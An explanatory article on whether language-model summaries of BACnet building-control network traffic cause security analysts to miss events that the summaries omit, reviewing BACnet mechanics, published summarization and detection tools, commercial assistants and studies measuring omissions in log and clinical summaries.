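# Automation bias in security operations: do AI summaries of industrial control traffic cause analysts to miss what the summaries omit?

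## What does a security analyst look at on a building-control network?

A building automation system is the network of sensors, controllers and workstations that runs a building's heating, ventilation, lighting, fire alarms and door locks. It is one kind of industrial control system, a group of computers and devices that run physical equipment. Like any computer network, it can be attacked, so someone has to watch its traffic. Reading raw network messages is slow, so researchers have begun using language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to write fluent prose on request, to summarize them. The analyst then reads a few paragraphs instead of thousands of messages, and may overlook whatever the paragraphs leave out. Such oversights can result from automation bias, a term used in research on pilots and plant operators for relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking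 and weighing information oneself.

### The work of a security operations center

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that watches an organization's networks for attacks and investigates alarms. Most alarms come from software, such as an intrusion detection system, which raises one when traffic matches a rule or departs from a learned pattern. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) divides the people who receive alarms into three tiers. Tier 1 analysts sort incoming alarms (triage), tier 2 analysts investigate the serious ones, and tier 3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work.

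*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes tier 1 work in detail, because two of the researchers joined the SOC of a large university as analysts during about fourteen months of fieldwork. A typical alarm concerned a suspicious outside address. The analyst looked the address up in reputation services, searched the central logs for the internal machine that had contacted it, worked out which device that was, and traced the device to a person. The analyst then either closed the ticket as benign or escalated it to colleagues who could investigate further and contain any damage. Most alarms are benign. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values between browser tabs and only a small fraction of the time on the judgment itself, which is why a SOC would want software to assemble the evidence.

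Handling alarms is only part of an analyst's job, because alarms cover only what somebody wrote a rule for or a program learned to flag. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for continuous monitoring of networks for unauthorized activity and for "deviations from expected activity". An anomaly is an event that departs from normal operation and deserves an analyst's attention, whether an attack, a fault or a mistake caused it.

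### How control networks differ from office networks

Much of the university routine does not work well on a control network. The machine at the other end of a message is usually another controller in the same building, with no person using it. Knowing whether a fan should have stopped is therefore more useful to the analyst than knowing the reputation of an outside address.

The basic unit is the control loop, which NIST explains in its 2023 guide to securing operational technology. A sensor measures a condition, such as the temperature of a room. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and signals an actuator, such as a valve or an air damper, to reduce the difference. The loop repeats for as long as the building operates.

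This makes the traffic regular. Manzella and Hastings (2026), in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models*, simulated the heating and cooling network of a small commercial building, where the controller polled its devices every 30 seconds in working hours and every 60 seconds at night. Real networks also produce repetitive traffic, and in large volumes. Tonejc, Güttes and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection in BACnet Networks*, observed about 16 million packets (units of network traffic) a day on a large university's building network, with little variation from one day to the next. Irvene (2021), in *Network Traffic Characterization and Intrusion Detection in Building Automation Systems*, captured 62.7 million packets in roughly eight months from one academic building with only 13 networked devices.

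Software can learn the traffic's regular pattern and flag departures from it, but a person cannot scroll through 16 million near-identical lines looking for an odd one. A single line may also mean little by itself. Graveto, Cruz and Simões (2023) point out in *A Network Intrusion Detection System for Building Automation and Control Systems* that most messages on such networks carry only a value like on/off or up/down.

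Activity on a building-control network has physical consequences. Ku, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Threat Identification for the BACnet Protocol Using Large Language Models* that opening and shutting a valve too often can send damaging pressure waves through the pipes, yet looks like a small fluctuation in the traffic statistics. Graveto and colleagues recount an attack on a German office building in which the engineering company lost contact with about three quarters of the automation devices. Staff had to work the lights from the central circuit breakers until a consultant recovered the key from the memory of a disabled device. The system had not kept even basic logs, so there was little to investigate afterwards.

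Few people know both security and building controls. In *BACnet Secure Connect*, a white paper from the committee behind the main building protocol, Fisher, Isler and Osborne (2019) concede that IT departments have "little capacity" to learn these systems. Tools have improved since then, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA now supports a free add-on that lets Zeek, a widely used traffic recorder, interpret building messages. But Manzella and Hastings found that the add-on splits its output across four logs. When a device changes a setting, the sender's details are in one log and the new value is in another, so the analyst has to join them.

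### One BACnet packet

BACnet is a standard protocol by which building devices such as thermostats, fans and door controllers exchange data and commands. It dates from 1995, and more than 25 million devices used it by 2019. An analyst who wants to see the traffic itself records it to a file, called a capture, and opens the file in a program such as Wireshark, which decodes the packets one by one. Suppose that one of them, sent to the unit that heats and circulates a building's air, contains the following:

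- service: WriteProperty
- object: analog output 3
- property: present-value
- value: 100
- priority: 8

In BACnet, an object represents a function of a device. The 2016 edition of the standard defines 60 types of object, from analog inputs, such as a temperature sensor, to elevator groups. An analog output represents something the device can set along a scale, here the valve that feeds hot water to the heating coil. An object's properties hold its data. The present-value property is the current setting, here a percentage. A service is an action that one device requests of another. The WriteProperty service changes a property, so this packet opens the heating valve all the way.

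Two other services make up much of what an analyst sees. Controllers poll their sensors with ReadProperty, which reads a value without changing anything. Who-Is is a broadcast request for devices on the network to identify themselves, and they reply with I-Am.

A BACnet write can carry a priority number because several parties may try to control the same valve. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* gives the examples of a schedule program, the facility manager and a service technician. Each output has sixteen priority slots and takes the value in the highest-priority occupied slot. Slot 1 is the highest and is for manual life-safety commands, such as those a firefighter might give. Slot 8 is for a manual operator, according to Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?*. Slot 16 is the lowest and receives any write that names no priority.

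Suppose the schedule has written 40 percent into slot 16 when the packet above arrives and writes 100 percent into slot 8. The valve opens fully. An hour later, the schedule writes 20 percent into slot 16. The device accepts the write, but the valve does not move because slot 8 still holds a value. The valve stays open until someone releases slot 8 by writing NULL, an empty value, into it, as Beckhoff's *Command prioritization* describes. Two packets that differ only in priority number can therefore have entirely different effects, and one override can keep every later schedule command from moving the valve.

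### What protects the packet

Plain BACnet/IP, the version that runs over ordinary internet-style networks, has no good way of checking who sent a command. As Manzella and Hastings note, any device on the network can read and write the values of any other. Older equipment also lacks encryption, so an intruder can read the traffic and alter it on the way. Designers once relied on isolation to protect these networks, but the search engine Shodan lists roughly 31,000 BACnet devices in the United States that anyone can reach from the internet.

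BACnet Secure Connect, part of the standard since its 2020 edition, addresses both gaps. It encrypts messages with TLS 1.3, which also protects modern websites, and the devices at both ends of a connection prove their identity with digital certificates. Traffic normally passes through a central hub. But Secure Connect runs alongside BACnet/IP and does not replace it. Fisher and colleagues describe buildings where a router connects the secure part to an older part, in which the wiring between devices remains open to anyone who can physically reach it. Ku and colleagues add that many installed devices lack the computing power for an upgrade.

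It is hard to say how common Secure Connect has become. Manzella and Hastings write that production networks rarely use BACnet's security extensions, but the paper they cite for this dates from 2015, before Secure Connect entered the standard. Where a site does use it, encryption hides the messages from the defender's recording as well as from the intruder. Chipkin's *BACnet Secure Connect in the CAS BACnet Stack* says that "a packet capture no longer tells you what happened". The analyst then needs logs from the devices or a tool that is part of the secure network.

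A certificate identifies the workstation that sent a command. It doesn't show what the command is for, or whether the person at the keyboard is the facility manager or someone who has taken over the manager's account.

### When a valid command is an anomaly

Intruders in a control network often do not need malicious software, because the protocol already provides the commands they want. Security specialists call this living off the land. According to Ku and colleagues, an attacker can use well-formed BACnet requests to change set points, schedules or safety settings, and detectors that look for known attack patterns may not tell these requests apart from routine administration.

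Normal and malicious traffic can look very similar, as in Manzella and Hastings's simulated building. Between 6:00 and 6:30 each evening, its controller sends a burst of WriteProperty requests that slow the fans and change the temperature set points because the occupants have gone home. The simulated attacker uses the same service on the same kinds of object to switch off fans and set extreme temperatures. The attacker's requests differ from the controller's in sender, time, value and priority.

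None of these details is conclusive by itself. A write from a device that has never written before is suspicious, but the device could be a new technician's laptop, and without authentication an attacker may be able to forge a familiar address. A fan that stops at two in the afternoon is odder than one that stops at six in the evening. A heating valve at 100 percent makes sense on the coldest day of the year but not in July. Priority 8 suggests a manual override, which might be part of either a repair or sabotage. The packet doesn't include the reason for the command, so the analyst may have to check a work order or phone the facility manager. But the analyst will do that only after noticing the packet and its details, and the statement "the controller adjusted several outputs" could describe either an ordinary evening or an attack.

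### Kinds of BACnet anomaly

The literature on intrusion detection describes several kinds, and they differ greatly in how much traffic they leave behind.

Floods are the easiest attacks to notice. An attacker sends so many requests that devices cannot keep up; in Manzella and Hastings's simulation, one flood consisted of about 100 ReadProperty requests a second. Reconnaissance is also easy to notice because the intruder broadcasts Who-Is messages to find devices and then reads every object on each one that replies, which no controller does in normal operation.

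Unwanted writes are much less noticeable. They include tampering with outputs and set points, and false data injection, in which the attacker overwrites a sensor's reading so that the controller responds to a false temperature. In one variant, the attacker replays genuine earlier readings so that every value looks plausible.

Another group of attacks abuses the message format. Tonejc and colleagues tested for covert channels, in which an intruder smuggles out information by sending one type of routing message for a 0 and another for a 1. They also looked for packets with impossible address lengths.

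Some anomalies come from mechanical faults, such as a cooling valve stuck closed, rather than attacks. Manzella and Hastings mention a separate dataset of these faults, and an analyst or a building engineer would want to know about them as much as about an attack.

Quiet attacks are also harder for software to detect. Manzella and Hastings trained five detection programs on normal traffic and scored them by F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses attack packets or flags normal ones. The best program overall scored 0.99 on both floods and 0.96 on reconnaissance, but 0.79 on tampering and 0.68 on replayed sensor data, where about 44 percent of the packets it flagged were normal. These figures come from a small simulated network, and the researchers withheld senders' addresses from the programs because the attacker's address would have revealed which packets were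 malicious. A detector in a real building could use addresses, but it would also face messier traffic.

Tonejc and colleagues reported a perfect score for one of their methods on unwanted writes. But their programs worked mostly from packet headers and hardly used the values inside the packets. Such a program can learn that a write is unusual on a given network, but it can't determine whether 100 percent is a sensible setting for the valve.

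### Summary omissions and omission errors

Suppose somebody sends a write command that opens the heating valve at 2 a.m. in July, and the analyst on the next shift starts with a language model's summary of the night's captured traffic. The summary covers the regular polling and a few Who-Is broadcasts but does not mention the write. This is a summary omission, meaning an event in the traffic that the summary does not report. It is a failure of the tool, whether or not anybody reads the summary.

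If the analyst reads the summary, sees nothing wrong and moves on, that is an omission error, which means failing to notice an event because an automated aid did not report it. The analyst could have found the event by opening the capture, which was still on the disk. Opening the underlying data to check or complete an aid's report is called verification. An alarm from a separate intrusion detection system might also have prompted the analyst to check the packets.

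In a commission error, by contrast, a person accepts wrong automated advice that other available information contradicts. The analyst would have made this error if the summary had described the write as part of the morning startup and the analyst had agreed, despite the packet's 2:00 timestamp.

The claim that summaries cause analysts to miss anomalies therefore has two steps: the summary must leave an event out, and the analyst must then not look for it. An omission does little harm if the analyst routinely opens the capture and searches it well. An analyst with 16 million packets and no summary would also overlook a great deal, so the claim holds only if analysts with a summary miss events that they would have found without it. No known experiment has tested this on control traffic, so the evidence for each step has to come from tests of the summarizing tools, experiments with pilots and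 plant operators, and studies of how people check what an AI system has written.

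## How do language models summarize BACnet traffic?

The most detailed published method comes from Panasonic, which monitors building networks as a security service. *Decoding BACnet Packets* (Sharma, Oba et al., 2024) describes a program that turns a packet capture into a few paragraphs of prose for a SOC analyst. A general-purpose language model with no special training in BACnet writes the prose. Most of the program's work goes into preparing the model's prompt.

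### From packets to prose

In one of the paper's examples, a device sends a WritePropertyMultiple request, a variant of WriteProperty that can change several properties at once. The request writes the value 100 to the present-value of analog output 28, at priority 1.

The program first parses the capture into packets and extracts each packet's sender address, receiver address and whole BACnet message, including the service, object, property and value.

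The program then adds device names. "Analog output 28" means little to anyone who did not install the system, but Panasonic keeps records of the devices in the buildings it monitors. The record for this object gives the name "AC-100 Server room temperature setting" and the type "AirConditioning". If there is no record, the program skips this step.

Next, the program looks up the service in a small database with a short description of what each BACnet service does. It searches by exact name, so the model always receives the right description.

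The fourth step is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a common technique in which a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. This gives the language model facts it may not have learned in training. Here the collection is the 2020 edition of the BACnet standard, split into short passages. A small auxiliary model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program converts the packet's contents in the same way, picks the three passages with the closest embeddings, and keeps the one that shares the most keywords with the packet. It checks keywords because ordinary RAG works best on questions in full sentences, and a packet has field names and values but few descriptive words.

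Finally, the program combines the packets, device names, service descriptions and passages into one prompt, removes repetition and has the model summarize the whole file. Sharma and colleagues ran Mixtral 8x7B, a freely downloadable model, on their own computer. They used a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision so it runs faster and on cheaper hardware.

The resulting summary of the server-room packet is accurate. It identifies the request, names the object, explains that priority 1 is the highest, and concludes that the air conditioning will adjust its server-room setting "to 100 units". It doesn't describe any of this as unusual, even though 100 degrees is far too hot for a server room in either Celsius or Fahrenheit, and priority 1 is meant for manual life-safety commands. The prompt didn't include the room's normal setting or who usually changes it, so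 the model had little to compare the command with.

The summary includes the event along with its value and priority, so this is not an omission. An analyst who knows building controls could spot the problem from the summary, but a newcomer to BACnet, one of the people the program is meant to help, might not.

In another of the paper's examples, a device tries to write NULL to a controller's object-list, which is the controller's inventory of its own objects, and the controller rejects the request. The summary correctly describes this as an attempt to clear the list, but it ends with a version "in simpler terms" that says only that the sender "tried to update the list". An analyst who read only the simpler version would not learn that the sender had tried to clear it.

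### The 2024 test

Sharma and colleagues tested the program on 19 BACnet samples that had set off an intrusion detection system. People who knew the protocol rated each summary from 1 to 5 for informativeness and accuracy. Informativeness was how much useful information the summary gave about the packet, and accuracy was whether it described the packet's purpose correctly, without anything that might mislead an analyst.

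Informativeness rose from 3.18 for the model without added context to 3.63 for the full system. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 4.86 to 4.89. The model could already describe a decoded packet correctly most of the time, since the field names are close to plain English. When the researchers used RAG without the service database, accuracy fell to 4.60 because the search sometimes returned irrelevant passages, which added misleading material to the summaries.

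Sharma and colleagues end the paper by warning that a capture with many packets can exceed the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. This can happen because the program adds reference text for every packet. They leave the problem for future work.

### PAIEL

Four of the same researchers and a new colleague have since built a successor called *PAIEL*, short for Packet Analysis and Insight Extraction using LLM (large language model). Kaneko, Okada and colleagues presented it at a workshop in February 2026.

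The main addition is context compression, which condenses the reference material before the final prompt. The program retrieves seven passages, combines them with the service description, splits the result into segments and keeps the four most relevant. A language model then extracts only the parts that explain terms in the packet. Compression applies only to the reference material, so it does not help with a capture that has too many packets. Kaneko and colleagues narrowed the task to explaining a single packet.

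They also added a measure called faithfulness, the fraction of an explanation's statements that the source material supports. If the packet and reference passages support seven of an explanation's eight statements, its faithfulness is 0.875. PAIEL averaged 0.876 on 50 public BACnet captures, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. On DNP3, a protocol common in power grids, it averaged 0.695, so about three statements in ten lacked support. An unsupported statement may still be true, but an analyst would have to check it elsewhere.

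| Setup | Informativeness, or "answer relevancy" (1–5) | Accuracy (1–5) | Faithfulness on BACnet (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.18 | 4.86 | not measured |
| RAG only | 3.26 | 4.60 | 0.844 |
| Service database only | 3.23 | 4.89 | 0.812 |
| Both (the 2024 system) | 3.63 | 4.89 | 0.863 |
| Both, with compression (PAIEL) | 3.82 | 4.84 | 0.876 |

The human ratings in the first four rows are identical in the two papers, although the 2026 paper calls informativeness "answer relevancy" and defines it slightly differently. The ratings are therefore one set of results, not a replication. The papers differ on who did the rating. Sharma and colleagues say it was people with knowledge of BACnet, while Kaneko and colleagues say it was one author. A single rater giving whole-number scores to 19 summaries could not produce an average of 3.18 (60 points would give 3.16 and 61 points 3.21), so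 Sharma and colleagues' account seems more likely.

Kaneko and colleagues then gave PAIEL to seven SOC analysts, a mix of novices and veterans. The analysts compared its explanations with those of an ordinary language model on their own packet files, which included security alarms, and rated both from 1 to 5. They wanted to use PAIEL much more (4.29 against 2.57) and expected it to save more time (4.43 against 3.86), though nobody timed the work. They rated PAIEL lower on readability (3.29 against 3.71) because its longer explanations overwhelmed some users.

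The rating for help in telling normal from abnormal traffic also fell, from 3.43 to 3.29. With seven raters, that difference amounts to one analyst giving one point less, so it is best read as no change. The added knowledge of the protocol therefore brought no visible benefit on the question that matters most for finding anomalies. Kaneko and colleagues also conclude that explaining the protocol is not enough for this purpose.

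The survey can't show whether AI help is better than none, because both options were AI explanations. None of its eleven published items covered how often the analysts would still open the packets.

### Missing events

Neither paper counted the events that a summary left out. Faithfulness doesn't capture these omissions because it measures only the statements in the summary. Suppose a night's capture holds 5,000 routine reads and one write that opens a heating valve in July. The summary "The controller polled its sensors throughout the night" would have a perfect faithfulness score of 1.0, even though it omits the write.

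Accuracy ratings also don't measure event recall, the share of the important events in the data that the summary reports. Informativeness ratings come closer, since a rater can mark down a thin summary, but measuring recall would require a list of the events each summary should have contained, and the raters had no such list.

The choice of samples also made omissions unlikely. Both human tests used packets from cases in which an alarm had already gone off, and a summary of one or two packets can hardly leave out the event that caused the alarm. Omission matters most if analysts apply the same method to whole captures, where nearly everything is routine and the summary has to drop most of it. They may then have no alarm to direct them to the packet that matters.

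### Whole captures

Long captures are difficult for language models even when the questions are simple. In *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?*, Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues (2026) gave four open models extracts from a public recording of ordinary, attack-free internet traffic and asked 19 factual questions about each extract. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, answered 60 percent of the questions fully correctly when the packets filled half of the available space in its context window, and 39 percent when they filled all of it. In the first run, those extracts contained 183 and 363 packets. Llama 3.1 70B, which received more packets because its window is larger, fell from 20 to 9.5 percent.

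The models still looked up addresses fairly reliably as the extracts grew, but they were much worse at counting packets and at following a connection across several packets. An analyst of BACnet traffic needs both of these skills, for example to notice that an override written at noon is still blocking the schedule's commands in the evening.

These models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best models can do now. But the volume of traffic is still a problem. In this experiment, each packet became one line of text of roughly 60 to 90 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that rate, the 16 million packets that Tonejc and colleagues counted each day on a university's building network would come to about a billion tokens, so some program has to select or condense the traffic before a model can summarize it.

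Programs that use language models to summarize BACnet traffic can lose information before it reaches the model. When a prompt was too long, the server software that Gosálvez-White and colleagues used cut it to half the size of the context window. They excluded those runs from the results. In an ordinary summarizing tool, a summary of the shortened prompt could look like a summary of the entire capture.

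A more careful approach condenses the traffic by conversation. *An LLM-Powered AI Agent Framework for Holistic IoT Traffic Interpretation* (Worae and Mastorakis, 2025) describes Revelation, a system for networks of connected devices. Revelation groups a capture into flows, each consisting of all the packets exchanged between two endpoints on the same ports. For each flow, it writes a short block of text with the addresses, number of packets, duration and protocol details, such as the BACnet services the devices used. It stores these blocks alongside logs and cleaned-up packet records, and a language model searches the collection when an analyst asks a question.

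This avoids the limit on prompt length. But the paper's description of a flow summary mentions BACnet services and not the values or priorities that a device wrote. If two controllers exchange thousands of reads and a few writes in a day, a summary could correctly state that the flow included WriteProperty without showing that one of the writes was dangerous. The packet records may still contain the value, but the analyst would have to ask about it.

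Worae and Mastorakis tested the system with 160 questions about four captures and scored the answers mainly by their similarity to reference answers. These scores measure whether the system can answer a question about an event, but not whether it would mention that event in an unprompted summary.

### Models that label traffic as normal or malicious

Other researchers have the model classify the traffic rather than describe it. A classifier also misses attacks, but its misses are easy to count because it must label every case.

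For BACnet, Ku and colleagues first translate each packet into a sentence, such as "a device is trying to overwrite the setting of a chilled-water valve." Three components then examine the packet. The first uses RAG to compare it with the BACnet standard, the device's usual behavior and known attacks. The second has a language model follow a fixed sequence of reasoning steps. The third applies rules from physics, for example that water cannot warm by 10°C in one second and that a closed valve should not have high flow behind it. A language model then uses the three results to label the traffic normal or an attack.

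The full system, built on the small model Mistral-7B, reached 95.12 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 0.96 on traffic from a campus in Singapore. F1 fell to 0.63 without RAG and to 0.83 without the physics rules. The language model alone scored close to zero.

These figures warrant caution. Ku and colleagues report testing on 40,000 samples, but the accuracies they give for different versions of the system (95.12, 65.85 and 63.41 percent) equal 39/41, 27/41 and 26/41, which suggests that the scores rest on only 41 cases. Their best configuration's average F1 over ten runs, 0.9185, also doesn't match the headline figure. And three quarters of the samples were attacks, so a program that labeled everything an attack would have reached 75 percent accuracy. On a real network, where attacks are rare, nearly all of that program's alerts would be false.

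In one example from Ku and colleagues, Mistral-7B without RAG described a command that wrote 100 to an analog output as a device "reporting its status". An analyst who accepted that description would make a commission error. Ku and colleagues do not report how often Mistral-7B made such mistakes. The raters in the Panasonic test found few of them in the plain output of Mixtral, a larger model.

Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, tested GPT-4o on Modbus, a simpler protocol than BACnet in which devices read and write numbered registers. Given written instructions and a few examples but no further training, the model labeled each message normal or critical. Its accuracy was about 0.98 on each of two public datasets. In the first, it caught 96.3 percent of the critical messages, while the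 best conventional program caught 88.2 percent. In the second, it caught all of them, but conventional programs were slightly more accurate overall.

Kong and colleagues converted each message into a short code before giving it to the model. The code includes the message's direction, type of command, device number, approximate length, approximate timing and any error, but leaves out the register's address and the value written to it. A command that sets a register to 40 therefore looks the same as one that sets it to 100 if the length and timing match. The instructions partly make up for this by telling the model to treat unexplained writes as critical, on the grounds that writes are rare in a stable power grid. That rule would work badly in a building like the one Manzella and Hastings simulated, where the controller sends a burst of legitimate writes every evening.

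Cost is another obstacle to checking every packet. Kong and colleagues put it at $0.42 to $1.42 per thousand messages, which would come to about $6,700 to $22,700 a day for 16 million packets. Ku and colleagues therefore suggest that a conventional intrusion detection system filter the traffic first and pass on only what looks suspicious. Any event the filter missed would never reach the language model.

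### Products on the market

Several companies that sell security tools for control networks now offer AI summaries, mostly of alarms and logs. In June 2026, Dragos released an assistant called EmberAI that helps sort alarms and prepare incident summaries and reports. The company promises that EmberAI's recommendations are "transparent and auditable" and that the analyst keeps the final decision. Dragos' brochure *The AI That Actually Knows OT* includes a sample request for a timeline of notifications on two devices. Such a timeline would omit any event that had not produced a notification.

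In January, Nozomi Networks (2026) announced Vantage IQ, an assistant that draws on a customer's own data about devices, communications and threats. Customers' requests include summarizing alarms and writing a search that would find a rogue device changing a set point, according to Nozomi Networks' *What's New in Nozomi Q2 2026* (2026). Users average 16 follow-up interactions per session, which the company takes as a sign that the answers are worth exploring. The company may be right, but users can ask follow-up questions without opening the packets. Neither Dragos's nor Nozomi's launch announcement includes any test of how often the assistant makes mistakes or omits something.

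Corelight comes closest to summarizing BACnet traffic itself. Its public-sector brochure lists BACnet among the protocols its software can interpret, and the company offers AI-generated summaries of network logs and ready-made prompts for summarizing message contents. It also advertises that an analyst can get from an alarm to the underlying packets "in seconds". That makes verification easier when there is an alarm, but a write command that raised no alarm would have no such link.

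## What do language-model summaries leave out?

Every summary leaves something out, and the danger in a SOC is that it omits an important event along with the routine ones. A program may drop the event before the data reaches the model, or the model may receive it and treat it as minor. The model's instructions may be about something else. The summary may also replace the event with a general statement, such as "the network operated normally".

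No known study has measured how often these omissions occur in summaries of BACnet traffic. The nearest evidence comes from security logs, home health sensors, radiology reports and doctors' notes. Many of the tests were small, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The results are therefore a better guide to how omissions arise than to how often current models make them.

### Three writes in 100,000 packets

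Suppose a building's network carries 100,000 packets during a night shift from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Nearly all of them are routine ReadProperty requests and replies. At 5:40 a.m., a device at an unfamiliar address sends three WriteProperty requests, one minute apart, that lower the set point for one floor's fresh-air supply from 40 percent to 30, then 20, then 10. No alarm goes off. The people who soon arrive to work on that floor will have too little ventilation, so an analyst would want to know who changed the setting.

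The three writes make up 0.003 percent of the packets. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers on language models and software logs, notes that the most revealing events are often rare and hard to find among background messages.

Suppose also that three other events in the shift deserve a mention: a controller restarted, a temperature sensor stopped replying for ten minutes, and a workstation sent an unusual burst of Who-Is broadcasts. The formula for event recall is:

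event recall = important events reported ÷ important events in the data

A summary that mentions the restart, the silent sensor and the broadcasts but not the writes has an event recall of 3/4, or 0.75. Its faithfulness could still be 1.0. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect.

Recall also has a weakness, since it counts every event equally. A summary that reported the writes but left out the restart would also score 0.75, yet it would be far more useful to the analyst.

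### Events that never reach the model

Each way of cutting or condensing a large capture for a model can lose the three writes.

The crudest way to give a log to a language model is to send as much of it as fits. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,694 log entries from a malware infection. Claude Sonnet 4 received 158 entries, DeepSeek V3 received 104, and four OpenAI models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2) received 22. These were the earliest entries in the log, and most recorded ordinary startup activity. All six models identified the infected computer, but none found the attacker's servers or web domains, which appeared only in later entries.

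Claude Sonnet 4 received 4.3 percent of the log. In the example shift, the first 4.3 percent would end at about 10:20 p.m., more than seven hours before the writes. A newer model might not solve this problem, because the limit probably came from the researchers' program. The four OpenAI models each received exactly 22 entries, even though their context windows are very different.

Cadet and colleagues' full system instead searches the whole log with a set of prepared queries and gives the model condensed results. With this system, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3 found everything on the researchers' list for the same infection; they had found half of it before. But condensing can lose events. In another malware case, the program passed on only the ten highest-ranked items of each kind, so it dropped the address of an eleventh server the attacker was using to control infected machines. In the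 BACnet example, a list of the ten busiest senders would almost certainly leave out a device that sent three packets.

Averages hide short events in a similar way. The fresh-air set point stayed at 40 percent until the last 20 minutes of the shift, so its average for the night is about 39 percent, which looks normal, but its minimum of 10 percent shows the drop. The statistic a programmer chose months earlier may therefore determine whether the model can detect the change.

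Filters can remove details needed to interpret an event. Gosálvez-White and colleagues found that models usually did better on packet captures when a filter kept only the fields of one protocol. When the context window was full, filtering raised the share of questions that Qwen 2.5 72B answered fully correctly from 39 to 46 percent. However, the TCP filter left out the source and destination IP addresses, so the models could not reliably distinguish two connections that used the same port numbers. A BACnet filter with the same fault would keep the three writes but drop the unfamiliar address, so they could look like the controller's own.

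The model may also not warn the reader that something is missing. When Gosálvez-White and colleagues' filter left an empty table, the correct answer was "None", but three of the four models often gave the table's column names or invented values.

### An overview compared with the full logs

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how models judge an alarm when given only an overview of the logs. They used half an hour of logs from a web server under attack and invented an alarm with only the text "Suspicious behaviour". The overview gave the number of events and alarms, the most common types of alarm, and the most active addresses. Four models each judged the alarm 100 times, labelling it malicious, benign or uncertain.

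None of the 400 answers was "malicious". In a second setup, the models could choose queries to run on the network logs and search the server's text logs for keywords. They then answered correctly 93 percent of the time on average.

| Model | "Malicious", overview only | "Uncertain", overview only | "Benign", overview only | "Malicious", with log queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
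| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 99% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 65% | 35% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 81% |

One of the strongest clues was a run of 286 failed logins to a single account. The models found it in the server's text logs. The overview covered only the network logs, so even a careful reader could not have found the failed logins there.

The two setups differed in more than access to the logs. The second also listed signs of an attack in its instructions, including repeated login failures, and used separate steps to plan the search and summarize the results. The experiment covered only one attack. GPT-5 mini had a perfect score, but on logs from a quiet period it answered "uncertain" every time, so it would never have cleared a false alarm.

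Most of the wrong answers were still useful, because a verdict of "uncertain" gives the analyst a reason to keep looking. A smoothly written summary of the same overview might not. Gemma 3 27B's verdict of "benign" would have suggested that no further investigation was needed.

A model that can search the logs may still miss the event. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, about as many as there are packets in the example shift. The models had to write their own queries and mark the exact time of each malicious event, with no hints about where to start. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, marked an average of 3.8 percent of the malicious events. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did worse.

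This task is much harder than the one Eilertsen and colleagues set, where an alarm had already identified the server and the half hour to examine. The scoring is also strict, since one event from an attack may be enough to start an investigation. The BACnet example should be easier to search because a single query for writes from new addresses would return all three packets, though a person or a model has to think of that query.

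### Events the model receives but leaves out

Even when a model receives the data intact, its summary may omit an important event. The clearest measurements of this come from medicine. *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (Shukla, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a public dataset on people with dementia whose homes contained health and movement sensors. The task resembles writing an analyst's shift summary because a model condenses a long series of mostly ordinary readings into a short daily report.

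The researchers tested summaries of 100 patient-days, each covering one person for one day. A program used fixed rules to list abnormal events, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 90 beats a minute, and separately noted any reading that stayed out of range for at least 30 minutes. The researchers then checked which of these events each summary mentioned. GPT-4o mini rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for clarity, which covered coherence, readability and professional tone.

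| What the model received | Model | Abnormalities reported | Clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 3.27 |
| Raw readings | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 4.00 |
| Raw readings | Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 1.70 |
| Raw readings | Gemma 3 27B | 2.1% | 1.44 |
| Statistics | Llama 3.2 3B | 18.8% | 3.38 |
| Statistics | Llama 3 8B | 33.3% | 4.00 |
| Statistics | Gemma 3 12B | 27.1% | 1.87 |
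| Statistics | Gemma 3 27B | 36.7% | 1.79 |
| Plots | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.7% | 2.71 |

Llama 3 8B received the highest clarity score in the test but reported none of the abnormalities. When it was given statistics, it reported a third of the abnormalities and its clarity score stayed the same, so a reader could not have used clarity to tell which set of summaries was better.

The scoring may be somewhat harsh on the models that had only raw readings. Doctors commonly treat a resting heart rate of up to 100 as normal, so a model could reasonably omit a reading of 93. A summary also had to name the measurement and explicitly call it abnormal, so "heart rate 104" alone would not count.

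These explanations are weaker for the models that received statistics. Their prompts included the minimum, maximum and average of each measurement and marked which readings were abnormal, so data lost before it reached the models cannot explain why they still left out between 63 and 81 percent of the abnormalities.

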